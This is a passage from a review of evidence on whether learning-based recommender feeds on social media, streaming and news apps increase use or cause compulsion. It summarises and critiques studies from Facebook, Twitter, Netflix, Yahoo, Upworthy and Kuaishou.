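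In the 2023 version, 93% of TikTok users valued their own account when others kept theirs, yet 64% were worse off because the app existed. For Instagram, the figures were 86% and 48%. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked about map apps in the same way, students wanted to keep them, which makes it less likely that the results came from a dislike of technology companies or from leading wording. One weakness is that students thought the mass deactivation of Instagram had only about a 45% chance of going ahead. However, those who thought it more likely were even keener to be rid of the app, so students' doubts probably made the result look smaller.

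This trap can catch people with perfect self-control. A limit on her own phone wouldn't help the student, because she fears missing out on what her friends are doing. But the trap doesn't explain why Allcott and colleagues' participants wanted limits on their own phones while their friends' use stayed the same. Self-control problems alone don't easily explain the students' answers either, because someone who just wanted help to stay away could have agreed to leave by herself for a small payment or none. Both problems seem to be real, and some students mentioned both. Fear of missing out was the most common reason they gave for staying, but they also cited entertainment, information and addiction.

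The trap also affects how to read deactivation experiments. They usually remove one person while her friends stay, so any benefit is net of what she misses. The benefit might be larger if everyone left together. Relatedly, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* that people valued other social apps more when TikTok disappeared for everyone than when they alone left it.

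Products that involve no learning agent can also trap people. In a survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, 44% of people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex said they would prefer a world without those brands.

### Why the figures differ

The results look contradictory when placed side by side.

| What researchers measured | Group | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms indicating a risk of Instagram addiction | US adult users | 2% of people | Nature Asia |
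| Agreement that they are addicted to Instagram | US adult users | 18% of people | Nature Asia |
| At least one sign of severe phone addiction, often or always | US adults with Android phones | 41% of people | Allcott and colleagues |
| Fall in use when people could set limits | US adults with Android phones | 16% of minutes | Allcott and colleagues |
| Use due to self-control problems, as estimated by a model | US adults with Android phones | 31% of minutes | Allcott and colleagues |
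| Users worse off because TikTok exists | US college students | 64% of people | Bursztyn and colleagues |

The figures differ partly because some are shares of people and others are shares of minutes. Suppose ten people each spend 100 minutes a day on an app but would prefer to spend 80. All ten have some unwanted use, 20% of their minutes are unwanted, and possibly none of them is addicted.

The thresholds differ too. The 41% includes anyone who often has at least one of nine problems, such as losing sleep or failing to cut down. On average, each problem affected only 11% of participants. Anderson and Wood's 2% includes only people whose symptoms together indicated a risk of addiction. The comparisons also differ. The 31% comes from comparing present use with use of the same apps by people who keep to their plans, whereas the 64% comes from comparing a world with TikTok to one without it.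 A student could be among the 64% and still not want to watch less as long as her friends are watching.

Together, the figures suggest that mild overuse is common and serious loss of control is rare, at least among adults. They are much less informative about teenagers.

None of these designs isolates the effect of the learning algorithm. The payments, limits and deactivations reduced use of whole apps, and no participant used the same app with a different way of choosing posts. People set their tightest limits on Facebook, followed by the web browser, which has no feed of its own, although many of the sites people open in it do. Lukoff and colleagues' search page changed the layout as well as the role of recommendations, and a front page of hand-picked videos might have been just as distracting. Isolating the algorithm's effect requires an experiment that changes only how the feed ranks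 its items.

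## Experiments that change what a feed is optimised for

Companies and researchers have run trials in which some users get a chronological feed while everyone else keeps the one ranked by a learning agent. Other experiments keep the learning agent but change its reward, for example by counting survey answers as well as clicks.

### Feeds in order of posting

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment during the 2020 US election in which some Facebook and Instagram users got a feed with the newest posts first for three months. The news report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023) puts the sample at around 40,000 volunteers, recruited through invitations in their feeds. Heavy users are more likely to see such invitations, so the effect on occasional users may differ.

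People with the newest-first feed spent on average 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). This review grew out of a workshop of 18 people from universities, a research institute and the companies that run large feeds. The news report gives a fall of around half, but the review's separate figures for each platform are probably more reliable.

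Other tests found effects in the same direction. In 2018, a partly chronological feed reduced time on Facebook by 3% after ten days, and time spent was still falling when the test ended. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and researchers later found that this group saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Several companies told the workshop that such differences last for months or years. This is strong evidence that learned ranking raises use, and that the increase is more than a novelty effect.

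It is weaker evidence about learning from engagement specifically. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the standard feeds contain many rules unrelated to engagement, such as penalties for low-quality sources. In the 2020 experiment, the newest-first feed showed people 70% more posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook and 20% more on Instagram. Some people may have left because their feed had more low-quality posts. The experiments also changed only what the participants saw, while the people posting were still writing for the learned feed.

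Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political polarisation or political knowledge. Neither outcome measures whether people were glad to spend less time on the apps.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked people directly about the posts that Twitter's ranking chose for them. At the time, the ranking combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed without letting them see the feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed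 each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

On average, people valued tweets from the learned feed only 0.06 standard deviations more than tweets from the chronological feed. They valued the learned feed's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than the chronological feed's. Tweets in the learned feed also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and made readers angrier, but also slightly happier.

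Twitter's own randomised tests had found that the learned feed kept people on the platform for longer, which Milli and colleagues did not measure. Together, the tests and their study suggest that the ranking was much better at holding people's attention than at finding tweets they said they wanted. However, ratings of single tweets can't show whether the extra time was unwanted. A reader might want all sixty tweets she read and still wish she had stopped after twenty, or value each tweet only a little more than before and be glad to have read twice as many.

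The researchers also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then picked each person's ten highest-scoring tweets from the twenty or so available. This feed contained less anger and less hostility between political groups. But most of the reduction came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. A feed that gives people what they ask for may therefore be calmer and more one-sided. Nobody used this feed, so its effect on time spent is unknown.

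The study covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also compared the learned feed with tweets from accounts the participants followed, some of which they may have found through the learned feed.

### Recommendations without personalisation

A chronological feed favours recent posts, which may suit news better than music or films. For music and films, a more natural comparison is a list that is the same for everyone. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment at Spotify in which personalised recommendations increased engagement compared with unpersonalised ones. This supports the claim that personalisation raises use, but people who find more music they like will also listen more, so the increase alone is not a sign of harm.

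An unpersonalised list may still learn from users' behaviour. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes, people listened to songs by unknown artists and could download them. When the site ranked songs by earlier downloads, songs that got ahead early became more visible and drew still more downloads. The most popular songs varied widely between identical copies of the site, and a song's quality, as judged by a control group, was a poor guide to its success. A positive feedback loop can make popularity a poor guide to quality even when everyone sees the same list. Comparing a personal feed with a popularity chart therefore tests the effect of personalisation, not learning from feedback. To test the effect of learning from feedback, the comparison would need to use a random order or some other fixed rule.

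### Better recommendations at Netflix

Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, studied what happens when an already advanced recommender improves. For 60 days in early 2025, a control group drawn from about 8.6 million subscribers kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the rest received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements included better models and changes to how heavily the system weighted plays, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings.

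The improved system increased viewing time by 0.37%, or about 27 seconds for someone who watches two hours a day. The number of days on which people watched something rose by 0.21%. These effects are small partly because both groups had a good recommender. Aridor and colleagues cite an estimate that going back to the leading algorithm of ten years ago would cut viewing days by 4%, about 20 times the gain from these two months of improvements.

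Netflix could have gained these minutes by matching people with programmes they liked, or by getting them to watch programmes they cared about less. Several results suggest better matching. Recommendations shifted from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, and people started more of their sessions with a recommended title. They also tried 1.2% more titles, watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, if the title was shorter), and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings.

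But the average title was no better a match than before. The share of titles that people watched for at least half an hour fell slightly, as did the share with a thumbs-up. The shares watched for at least 15 or 45 minutes did not clearly change. The number of good matches can rise while their share falls. For example, a hypothetical viewer starts ten titles a month and sticks with eight. With better recommendations, she starts twelve and sticks with nine. She has found one more programme she likes, but her success rate has dropped from 80% to 75%.

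Aridor and colleagues found some support for this explanation, since people tended to like titles less the more they had already played. But when the researchers tried to allow for the extra titles, they could not tell whether the matches had become better or worse. So Netflix helped people find more programmes they would stick with, but the experiment doesn't show that the programmes were better. It also didn't measure whether people had wanted to spend the evening watching. A thumbs-up doesn't show this, because the late sleeper might give one to the episode that kept her awake.

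### Adding survey answers to the ranking

Companies can also ask people about individual posts and use the answers in the ranking. A typical ranking formula predicts several responses to an item and adds them up, with a weight for each. In a simplified version with one survey question,

Score = P(click) + w × P("worth my time")

where w is the weight on the survey. Suppose a misleading headline has a 30% chance of a click and a 10% chance of a "worth my time" answer, while a guitar lesson has chances of 10% and 60%. With w = 0, the headline wins by 0.30 to 0.10. With w = 0.5, the lesson wins by 0.40 to 0.35.

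Most people never answer a survey about most posts, so companies train a model on the few answers they get and use it to predict the rest. The formula then gives weight to these predictions, which can be poor. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were using surveys of this kind. One reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation.

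The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. People respond differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is "good for the world", and they may say that almost anything interesting was worth their time. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A question chosen this way may serve a worthwhile purpose, but the answers are not a neutral record of what users want for themselves.

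In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers reduced views of misinformation by 12%. In another analysis, Facebook trained a model on people's clicks on the small X that hides a post. Using the model's predictions in the ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. Both changes improved what people saw, but neither result shows that people found it easier to stop scrolling.

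Effects on people's lives have been harder to find. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a 2018 change meant to promote "meaningful social interaction", and found no difference in wellbeing between users who had the change and users who had gone without it for six months. Ranking changes usually move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. But Cunningham and colleagues note that an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. YouTube has tested a recommender change aimed at the 5% of users who saw the most "unhealthy" content, which is a better way to look for concentrated harm.

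Few users change their settings when the choice is left to them. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Neither figure is a good measure of how many people want to see likes.

### When short and long tests disagree

Companies usually test a change for a week or two before releasing it. They may also withhold it from a small group of users, called a holdback, for six to twelve months. Cunningham and colleagues report three cases in which the early result was misleading.

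| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a test group | Views up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdback group after three months |
| YouTube began to reward watch time as well as clicks | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |

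One explanation is that a change can make each visit longer but leave people less keen to come back. Suppose clickbait lengthens visits by 4% but reduces the number of visits by 0.5% each week. After two weeks, total weekly time is still up by 3%, and a company that stopped the test there would keep the clickbait. The gain disappears in the eighth week, and after half a year total weekly time is down by almost 9%.

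If a feed slowly builds a habit, an early test underestimates how much it will eventually raise use. The 2018 Facebook test is consistent with this, because use was still falling ten days after people lost the learned feed. But there is a simpler explanation: people may have taken a while to notice that their new feed was less interesting, and then opened the app less often. A long test alone cannot show which explanation is right.

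Long tests weaken the view that companies must choose between quality and revenue. In the Facebook and YouTube cases, the better content eventually brought more use. But these tests still measure success by use, so a longer test, like a longer planning horizon, can favour content that brings people back for reasons they regret.

### Sending fewer notifications

This difference matters for notifications, because a reminder can bring someone back today but annoy her into switching off all reminders next month. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* describes a system that predicts how likely a person is to open the app after receiving a notification, using data such as which notifications she has clicked before and how long she has been away.

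A high chance of opening the app after a notification doesn't mean the notification made a difference. Imagine a woman who looks at Instagram every evening at seven. If she gets a notification at five to seven, she has a 90% chance of opening the app within the hour, but she would have the same chance without it. A second user has a 20% chance with a notification and a 5% chance without one. A system that ranks by predicted clicks favours the first user, even though only the second becomes more likely to open the app, by 15 percentage points.

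Instagram switched from a click-based system to estimating how likely a notification was to bring in someone who would otherwise have stayed away. Meta (2022) reports that it then sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement. Many of the dropped notifications were evidently unnecessary even for the company, and people were interrupted less. However, the remaining notifications are the ones most likely to cause an extra visit, so they could be the worst ones for a person who is trying to cut down. Testing this would require following people who had said they wanted to use Instagram less, because engagement figures cannot show whether it happened.

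### Return visits and lasting value

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging recommendations by whether people come back. Like the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, it assumes that people act on both impulse and reflection, so the time spent within a visit may reveal little about how much they value the content. Its recommender uses a temporal point process, a model of when events happen, to infer that value from the timing of visits.

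An invented example shows why it helps to count visits over a longer period. A gossip clip leads, on average, to 0.5 extra visits the next day and none after that. A guitar lesson leads to 0.05 extra visits a day for thirty days, or 1.5 in total. An agent rewarded for next-day visits learns to show the clip, while one rewarded for visits over the whole month learns to show the lesson.

If the gossip clip also leaves a small habit of checking the app, worth 0.04 extra visits a day over the same thirty days, its total becomes 1.7 and the agent again chooses the gossip. Looking further ahead separates brief effects from lasting ones, but a habit is a lasting effect too. Cunningham and colleagues define retention as a measure of the "active choice" to use a platform, which fits the guitarist better than it fits the man who deletes the app and reinstalls it within days.

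A related model makes the same assumption about return visits. Saig and Rosenfeld, in *Learning to Take a Break*, warn that pushing people to consume more can lead to burn-out or addictive habits, and propose an agent that learns when to suggest a break to each user. In the later version, *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), a good recommendation makes the next visit come sooner, and a run of poor ones makes visits rarer until the user leaves. The user's interest also wears out with long use, so a break can increase engagement over time by preventing burn-out. That suits someone who enjoys the app, but for a person with a compulsion, breaks might keep the app bearable when she would otherwise have quit in disgust.

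Return visits are more informative when combined with evidence that a habit would not produce. A company could ask people a week later whether they were glad they came back, or check whether the people returning more had set a goal of using the app less. Several platforms told the workshop that predicted answers to at least one of their surveys were correlated with long-term retention, so value and return visits probably do go together for many users. Milli and colleagues caution that it is still largely untested whether people end up better off when a feed follows what they say they want.

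### How long a trial of compulsion would take

The chronological-feed experiments show that learned ranking raises use, but not that it makes use hard to stop, because none of the published results follow people's attempts to cut down. The 20% fall on Facebook even suggests that many people spent the extra minutes only while they had an appealing feed. A small group may still have kept scrolling just as much, or moved to another app.

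A trial of compulsion would have to track such attempts over time. Some signs, such as repeatedly deleting and reinstalling an app, could appear within a few months, but a disorder would take longer to establish. If researchers required symptoms to last twelve months, as the standard for gaming disorder does, and the problem took six months to develop, the trial would have to run for about eighteen months, and preferably two years. Twitter's chronological group shows that a company can keep users on separate feeds for that long.

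It would also need many participants. Suppose 1% of people on a chronological feed developed a serious problem and 2% did on a learned feed. Under the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), each group would need about 2,300 people who stayed to the end. If the share on the learned feed were only 1.2%, each group would need about 43,000. Large platforms could easily manage either number, but few outside researchers could.

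Most existing experiments took the learned feed away from people who had used it for years. This tests whether removing the feed helps, but not whether it caused the habit, because a habit may outlast the feed that created it. A trial to test whether learned ranking causes compulsion should start with new users, or at least with people who have no trouble stopping. At the end, the researchers could move everyone to the chronological feed for a month and offer help to cut down. If people from the learned group still found it harder to cut down, the feed would have changed them rather than just given them more to watch.

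## News aggregators

A news aggregator collects stories from many sources and selects which ones to show each reader. It has to select them quickly because news goes stale. In one commercial app, the average story received its last click 4.1 hours after publication. Two published systems used learning agents to select stories. The first, from 2010, learned from clicks, and the second, from 2018, also learned from return visits.

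### Yahoo's front page

The main panel on Yahoo's front page featured one story at a time, from a pool that human editors refreshed every hour. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, designed a bandit algorithm to pick the featured story for each visitor. A click earned it one point. For each visit, it follows four steps:

1. It describes the visitor with a few numbers that record how closely she resembles each of five groups of readers. The groups come from past clicks combined with age, sex, location and activity on Yahoo's sites.
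2. It predicts how likely she is to click on each story in the pool, based on how similar readers have responded.
3. It adds a bonus to each prediction, which is larger when it has little data on how such readers respond to that story. It then shows her the story with the highest total.
4. It records whether she clicked and updates its estimates. It learns nothing directly about how she would have responded to the other stories.

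The bonus makes the algorithm try new stories without wasting many visits on poor ones. In a simpler version that ignores differences between readers, the bonus is a constant divided by the square root of the number of times the story has been shown. If the constant is 0.5, an old story with 10,000 showings and a 5% click rate scores 5% + 0.5% = 5.5%. A new story with 100 showings and a 4% click rate scores 4% + 5% = 9%, so the algorithm shows the new one. If the new story's click rate stays at 4%, its score falls below 5.5% after about 1,100 showings, and the algorithm goes back to showing the old story.

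Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of more than 33 million visits from 2009, when Yahoo showed some visitors randomly picked stories. The algorithm went through the records in order and picked a story for each visit. If its pick matched the story the visitor had seen, it counted the result and learned from it. Otherwise it skipped the visit. This method gives a fair estimate of how the algorithm would have performed live, provided that visits are independent.

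The personalised algorithm got 12.5% more clicks per showing than a simple bandit that treated all readers alike. The simple bandit itself got about 60% more clicks than random picks from the same pool, so most of the gain came from learning which stories were popular overall. Personalisation still added something that no single ranking for all readers could, since the personalised algorithm also beat a system given each story's overall click rate in advance.

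This is good evidence that learning from clicks produces more clicks, because the random picks came from the same editors' pool. It is weaker evidence about overall use, because the test covered only one panel, and a visitor who clicked more there might have clicked less elsewhere on the page. Treating visits as independent also ignores slow changes that matter for habit, such as a story making someone more likely to check the news the next day.

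### A reward for coming back

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DRN*, used reinforcement learning to take later visits into account. Their agent earns a reward of

Reward = click + 0.05 × activeness

where a click counts as 1 and activeness is a score between 0 and 1 for how often the reader has been returning. The score rises by 0.32 at each return and fades in between, losing about 65% of its value over a day. Someone who opens the app once every 24 hours stays at about 0.5, just after each visit. Someone who opens it every 12 hours settles at about 0.8, and someone who opens it every eight hours reaches the maximum.

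The agent also plans ahead. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a reader who is equally likely to click on a thunderstorm warning and a story about the basketball player Kobe Bryant. Once he has read the warning, he needs no more news about the storm, but the basketball story will probably lead him to read more about basketball. The agent therefore ranks the basketball story higher, and he may well enjoy the extra reading. But the agent's planning horizon is short, since a reward one step ahead counts for 40% of an immediate one and a reward three steps ahead for only about 6%.

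Zheng and colleagues ran their system in a commercial news app for a month, with 64,610 users divided evenly among ten algorithms. The table shows the results as they added parts to their basic model. The last column shows how similar the stories people clicked on were to each other, so a lower figure means more varied reading.

| Version | Share of recommended stories clicked | Similarity of clicked stories |
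|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 1.00% | 0.155 |
| With planning ahead | 1.11% | 0.194 |
| With planning and activeness | 0.89% | 0.171 |
| With planning, activeness and guided exploration | 1.13% | 0.122 |

Planning ahead raised the click rate by about a tenth and made people's reading less varied. Adding a reward for return visits then lowered the click rate by a fifth, so this reward can evidently conflict with a reward for clicks. Guided exploration, in which the agent tests slightly altered copies of itself and moves towards those that do better, more than made up the loss and produced the most varied reading. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often readers came back, so their trial cannot show whether the reward increased return visits or made the app harder to leave. All ten groups received news chosen by a learning algorithm, so there was no fixed feed for comparison.

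Later work was explicitly designed to make people use products more often. *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a paper partly by staff of the video company Kuaishou, aims to increase both the number of items people consume per visit and the number of visits. It lists news among the products people use in such visits. In its method, a person or program compares two histories of use and marks the better one, and the agent learns its reward from these judgements. Rising use counts as better because the paper treats it as a sign of satisfaction. Use also rises when someone is becoming compulsive, so the agent would be rewarded for that too.

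### What BBC readers clicked on

What an agent learns from clicks depends on which stories attract them. Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini (2012) studied this in *What Makes Us Click?*, using the lists of top stories and most popular stories that news sites published in 2010. They paired top stories that became popular with top stories from the same site and day that did not, and used many such pairs to train a model that learned a weight for each word in the headline and short description. The sum of these weights is a story's appeal score, which can be calculated for any story, including those from other outlets.

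The researchers then used the model of BBC readers to score a year of top stories from 33 British and American outlets. Three tabloids, the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun*, scored highest, while the BBC came 25th. The *Daily Telegraph*, a broadsheet, came fourth, and the BBC's own most popular stories scored about as high as the *Mirror*'s top stories, so the ranking does not show that BBC readers want a tabloid. They could already find appealing stories on the BBC site, where editors had mixed these with others that attracted fewer clicks.

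Readers also clicked on serious news. Politics scored higher than entertainment among BBC readers, although health and entertainment did better across the six audiences that the researchers modelled. In a follow-up, *The Appeal of Politics on Online Readers*, the same researchers found that public affairs content made stories less appealing to 12 of 14 audiences. Emotional language may explain part of the tabloids' lead. Across 31 outlets, those with a larger share of emotionally loaded adjectives tended to have more appealing stories (correlation 0.68).

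The models predicted clicks better than chance, but not very accurately. They also had no access to photographs, which may have attracted some of the clicks. Hensinger and colleagues point out that people click on articles for different reasons than they choose outlets. The BBC's readers had chosen the BBC even though the tabloids were a click away. An aggregator that ranked stories from all 33 outlets by predicted clicks would show them more tabloid stories, partly overriding that choice.

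### Negative words in headlines

The BBC study compared different stories, so it cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the events. Upworthy, an American site known for clickbait, ran thousands of tests that isolate the wording. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, and the site showed each one to a small share of visitors. According to Nieman Lab, it then switched to the headline with the most clicks. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one headline got a click rate of 12.3% and another got 5.5% for the same article.

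Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, started with 22,743 of these tests and kept 12,448 that compared different headlines. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by about 1%. These are relative changes. Since the average click rate was 1.39%, one more negative word would bring in about 32 extra clicks per 100,000 showings, on top of 1,390. That matters to a publisher with millions of readers, but it is little evidence that readers cannot resist negative headlines.

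Among negative words, those associated with sadness raised clicks, those associated with fear lowered them, and the result for anger was inconclusive. Longer headlines also got more clicks, and a typical difference in length affected clicks more than a typical difference in negativity. Stories published late in the period had lower click rates than early ones. Robertson and colleagues think this may be because the clickbait style had lost its novelty. A growing habit should have made readers click more over time.

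Matias, Munger and colleagues, who compiled the archive of tests, later issued a correction because visitors may not have been properly randomised in 7,004 tests (22% of the total). According to the Upworthy Research Archive (2024), seven research teams repeated their analyses without these tests, and none of their findings changed materially.

It is less clear whether the result applies to other sites. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) extended it to headlines that also mention social groups, but it used the Upworthy tests too. The preprint *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* combines over 150,000 headline experiments, many from 398 news platforms around the world, with five further experiments on 8,369 people. It finds that the effect of negative language varies widely and depends on the reader's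 goals. An agent trained on clicks might therefore learn to favour negative headlines on one site and positive ones on another.

### Why a click is weak evidence of compulsion

A click on a news story can have more ordinary explanations than compulsion, the most obvious being curiosity. A headline that withholds the key fact gives people a reason to open the story, and many will be satisfied once they know the answer. Bad news can also be useful, as when someone reads about a flood near her parents' house. Digital News Report's *What Do News Readers Really Want to Read About?* makes the general point that data on clicks and shares reveal very little about why people choose the news they do.

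Clicks also depend on what else is on the page. Suppose a reader sees a celebrity divorce, a budget report, a football score and a profile of a judge, and clicks on the divorce. She has shown that it appealed to her more than the other three at that moment. She might have preferred a story that wasn't there, and she could have closed the page without much effort. The BBC model learned from similar comparisons between stories that made the popular list and stories that didn't.

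The Upworthy tests avoid part of this problem because they compare headlines for the same story, so a headline cannot win by leading to a better article. But a winning headline may have described the story more clearly to people who would enjoy it, or it may have misled people who wouldn't. To find out which, researchers would have to ask readers afterwards whether the story was worth opening.

The main reason for caution is that these studies don't follow individuals, and compulsion is a pattern in one person's behaviour over time. The Upworthy archive contains only totals for each headline, so thirty extra clicks could come from thirty mildly curious people or from a few who couldn't stop. More than 98% of showings led to no click, but a small minority of readers might still have clicked on everything.

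### Doomscrolling

Doomscrolling means continuing to read bad news even though it makes one feel worse. In PsyPost's *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption, study suggests*, Claire Robertson, who led the headline study, said of her own doomscrolling during the pandemic, "I knew it made me feel bad, but I kept going back". Her account shows a conflict between judgement and behaviour that a click alone does not show, but it is one person's recollection, and she does not say whether she tried to stop.

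As with games, a measure of problematic news use would have to be based on failed attempts to cut down rather than hours spent, because someone whose town is in the path of a wildfire has good reason to refresh the news all night. A survey would probably find more problematic use during a pandemic than in a quiet month, even if no aggregator changed its algorithm.

That also makes the cause hard to identify. Even a front page chosen entirely by human editors would have been full of alarming stories in the spring of 2020. Robertson and colleagues' headline tests cannot show whether learning agents made matters worse, because they measured clicks and not how readers felt. The finding that fear words reduced clicks is slight evidence against the idea that frightening headlines drive doomscrolling, although Upworthy presented itself as a positive news site and its tests ended in 2015.

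The news studies answer only two of the four questions, and only for clicks. Learning agents can get more clicks from the same pool of stories, and the comparison with random picks shows that learning is the cause. The studies do not establish whether readers regret the extra reading or find it hard to stop. Finding out would take a trial that compares a learning agent with an editor's selection and tracks readers' attempts to cut down.

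## Short-video and social feeds

Short-video feeds play clips automatically, without the click needed to open a news story, so they learn mainly from how long people watch. The companies that own them have faced lawsuits and regulatory cases over addiction, so the evidence includes company documents and testimony as well as research.

### What the feeds are rewarded for

When YouTube began to reward watch time as well as clicks, clicks fell but retention rose, according to the review by Cunningham and colleagues. Watch time is hard to compare across videos of different lengths, because twenty seconds could be the whole of a short clip or only the start of a ten-minute video. Completion rate, the share of a video that someone watches, corrects for this but favours very short clips.

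Kuaishou has explored rewards based on what users do beyond the current video. For example, Xue and colleagues designed a method to get people to watch more per visit and visit more often. These changes are hard to trace to particular recommendations. If a woman visits more often in May than in April, nobody can tell which of the hundreds of clips she saw brought her back. Rewarding the agent only at the end of each visit would give it too little feedback to learn from.

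Their method, which learns from a judge's comparisons of users' histories, gets around this by training a model to give every single recommendation a reward, so that the totals explain the judge's choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards for two histories,

P(judge prefers history 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the model predicts that the judge will prefer the first history 73% of the time. If the judge's choices differ from these predictions, training adjusts the rewards. The agent then learns to recommend whatever brings the most reward.

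The judge rates rising use as better, whether it comes from the guitarist's new lessons or from the man who has just reinstalled the app. If a woman decides to cut down and succeeds, her use falls, and the judge rates her history as worse. The agent may then learn to avoid the kinds of clip it showed her while she was cutting down.

Xue and colleagues report that their method beat earlier ones on three tasks they designed, but this doesn't establish that Kuaishou's app uses it. The method would also work with other judges, including users themselves, who could compare two of their own weeks and mark the one they were happier with. The agent would learn from their judgement instead of their activity.

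### Interest that rises and falls within a session

Xu and colleagues looked for signs of addiction in viewing logs from two datasets. THU covers about a million views by 10,000 volunteers on a short-video app. KuaiRec covers 1,411 Kuaishou users over two months in 2020 and is unusually complete, because almost all of them saw almost all of the same 3,327 videos. The researchers counted a new session whenever a user went more than an hour between videos.

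Logs don't record enjoyment, so Xu and colleagues gave each view a preference score, which adds the estimated chance of a click to the completion rate. They then fitted the equation

Preference score = aC − ½bC² + wCT

where C is the time spent on the current video, on a logarithmic scale, and T is a stock of earlier watching in the same session, their version of habit stock. The initial appeal of watching is a, and b is how quickly that appeal wears off. The term w measures reinforcement. If it is positive, more watching earlier in the session goes with a larger gain from watching now.

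Xu and colleagues found a positive w in both datasets. The score peaked at 6.7 minutes in THU and 4.9 minutes in KuaiRec. They call the rise before the peak the addiction phase and the fall after it the recovery phase.

They also applied the method to other services. On an app that mixes text and video, the rise lasted about 30 seconds for text and two to three minutes for video. On the Chinese shopping site Taobao, they found almost no sign of the pattern. This may be partly because the Taobao logs record which advertisements people saw and clicked, and advertisements have no obvious equivalent of a completion rate.

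The value of w also varied with how often people used short video. It was close to zero for people with fewer than 100 views and highest for those with 100 to 200. People with more than 300 views had a moderate w but a later peak.

### Watch time on both sides of the equation

The main problem with the analysis is that watch time appears on both sides of the equation. C depends only on watch time, and the completion rate is watch time divided by the video's length. Watching a given video for longer therefore raises its completion rate by definition, whatever the viewer thinks of it.

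The curve may also fall at long watch times mainly because people leave longer videos unfinished, rather than because they get tired. An example record in the paper describes someone who watched 33 seconds of a 198-second video, a completion rate of 0.17. Someone who watched all of a 33-second video would have the same C but a completion rate of 1. Views that last several minutes come mostly from longer videos, which people may be less likely to finish.

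In the main analysis, the most recent video accounts for about 90% of the total weight in the stock T, because the weights shrink by 90% with each step back to an earlier video. T also returns to zero at the start of each session, so it can't capture a habit that builds up over weeks. Xu and colleagues found that the peak moved little when the weights shrank more slowly, but viewing from the day before was still excluded.

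A positive w may also reflect differences in how much free time a user has. She may finish most clips on a free evening but swipe through them on a busy morning. Long views will then tend to occur together, even if no clip makes her want the next one.

The peaks are also hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues calculate them as a/b, which is correct only when T is zero. If the user has already been watching, the peak is at (a + wT)/b. Because the scale is logarithmic, an extra 0.1 would move the peak from 6.7 minutes to about 8.4. C is the time spent on one video, but the researchers plot the curve against cumulative watch time. They note that their peaks agree with a study in which students watched for an average of 5.63 minutes, but that study was about video lectures.

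Even a perfectly measured peak would be weak evidence of compulsion. A viewer whose interest grows for seven minutes and then fades until she leaves has no trouble stopping. A viewer who keeps watching for an hour after her interest fades may well have trouble stopping, but that hour would count as recovery.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that younger people are more susceptible, and that women are slightly more susceptible than men. However, their percentages for the three age groups add up to 100, as do those for men and women, so they look like shares of everyone with a positive w rather than rates within each group. If so, we can't interpret the 50.7% figure for women without knowing what share of the whole sample they were.

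### Reordering clips for a simulated viewer

The same researchers trained a language model, AddictSim, to predict how long a given user would watch each video, using the fitted equation as the reward. On the THU data, its average error per session was 70% lower than the untrained model's and 11% lower than the best alternative training method's.

Xu and colleagues then used AddictSim to test a more varied feed. They took the videos from real sessions, moved those from less popular categories earlier in the order, and used the simulator to predict new watch times. The peak fell from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and w became negative. They conclude that similar videos in a row prolong watching and that variety can disrupt addictive patterns.

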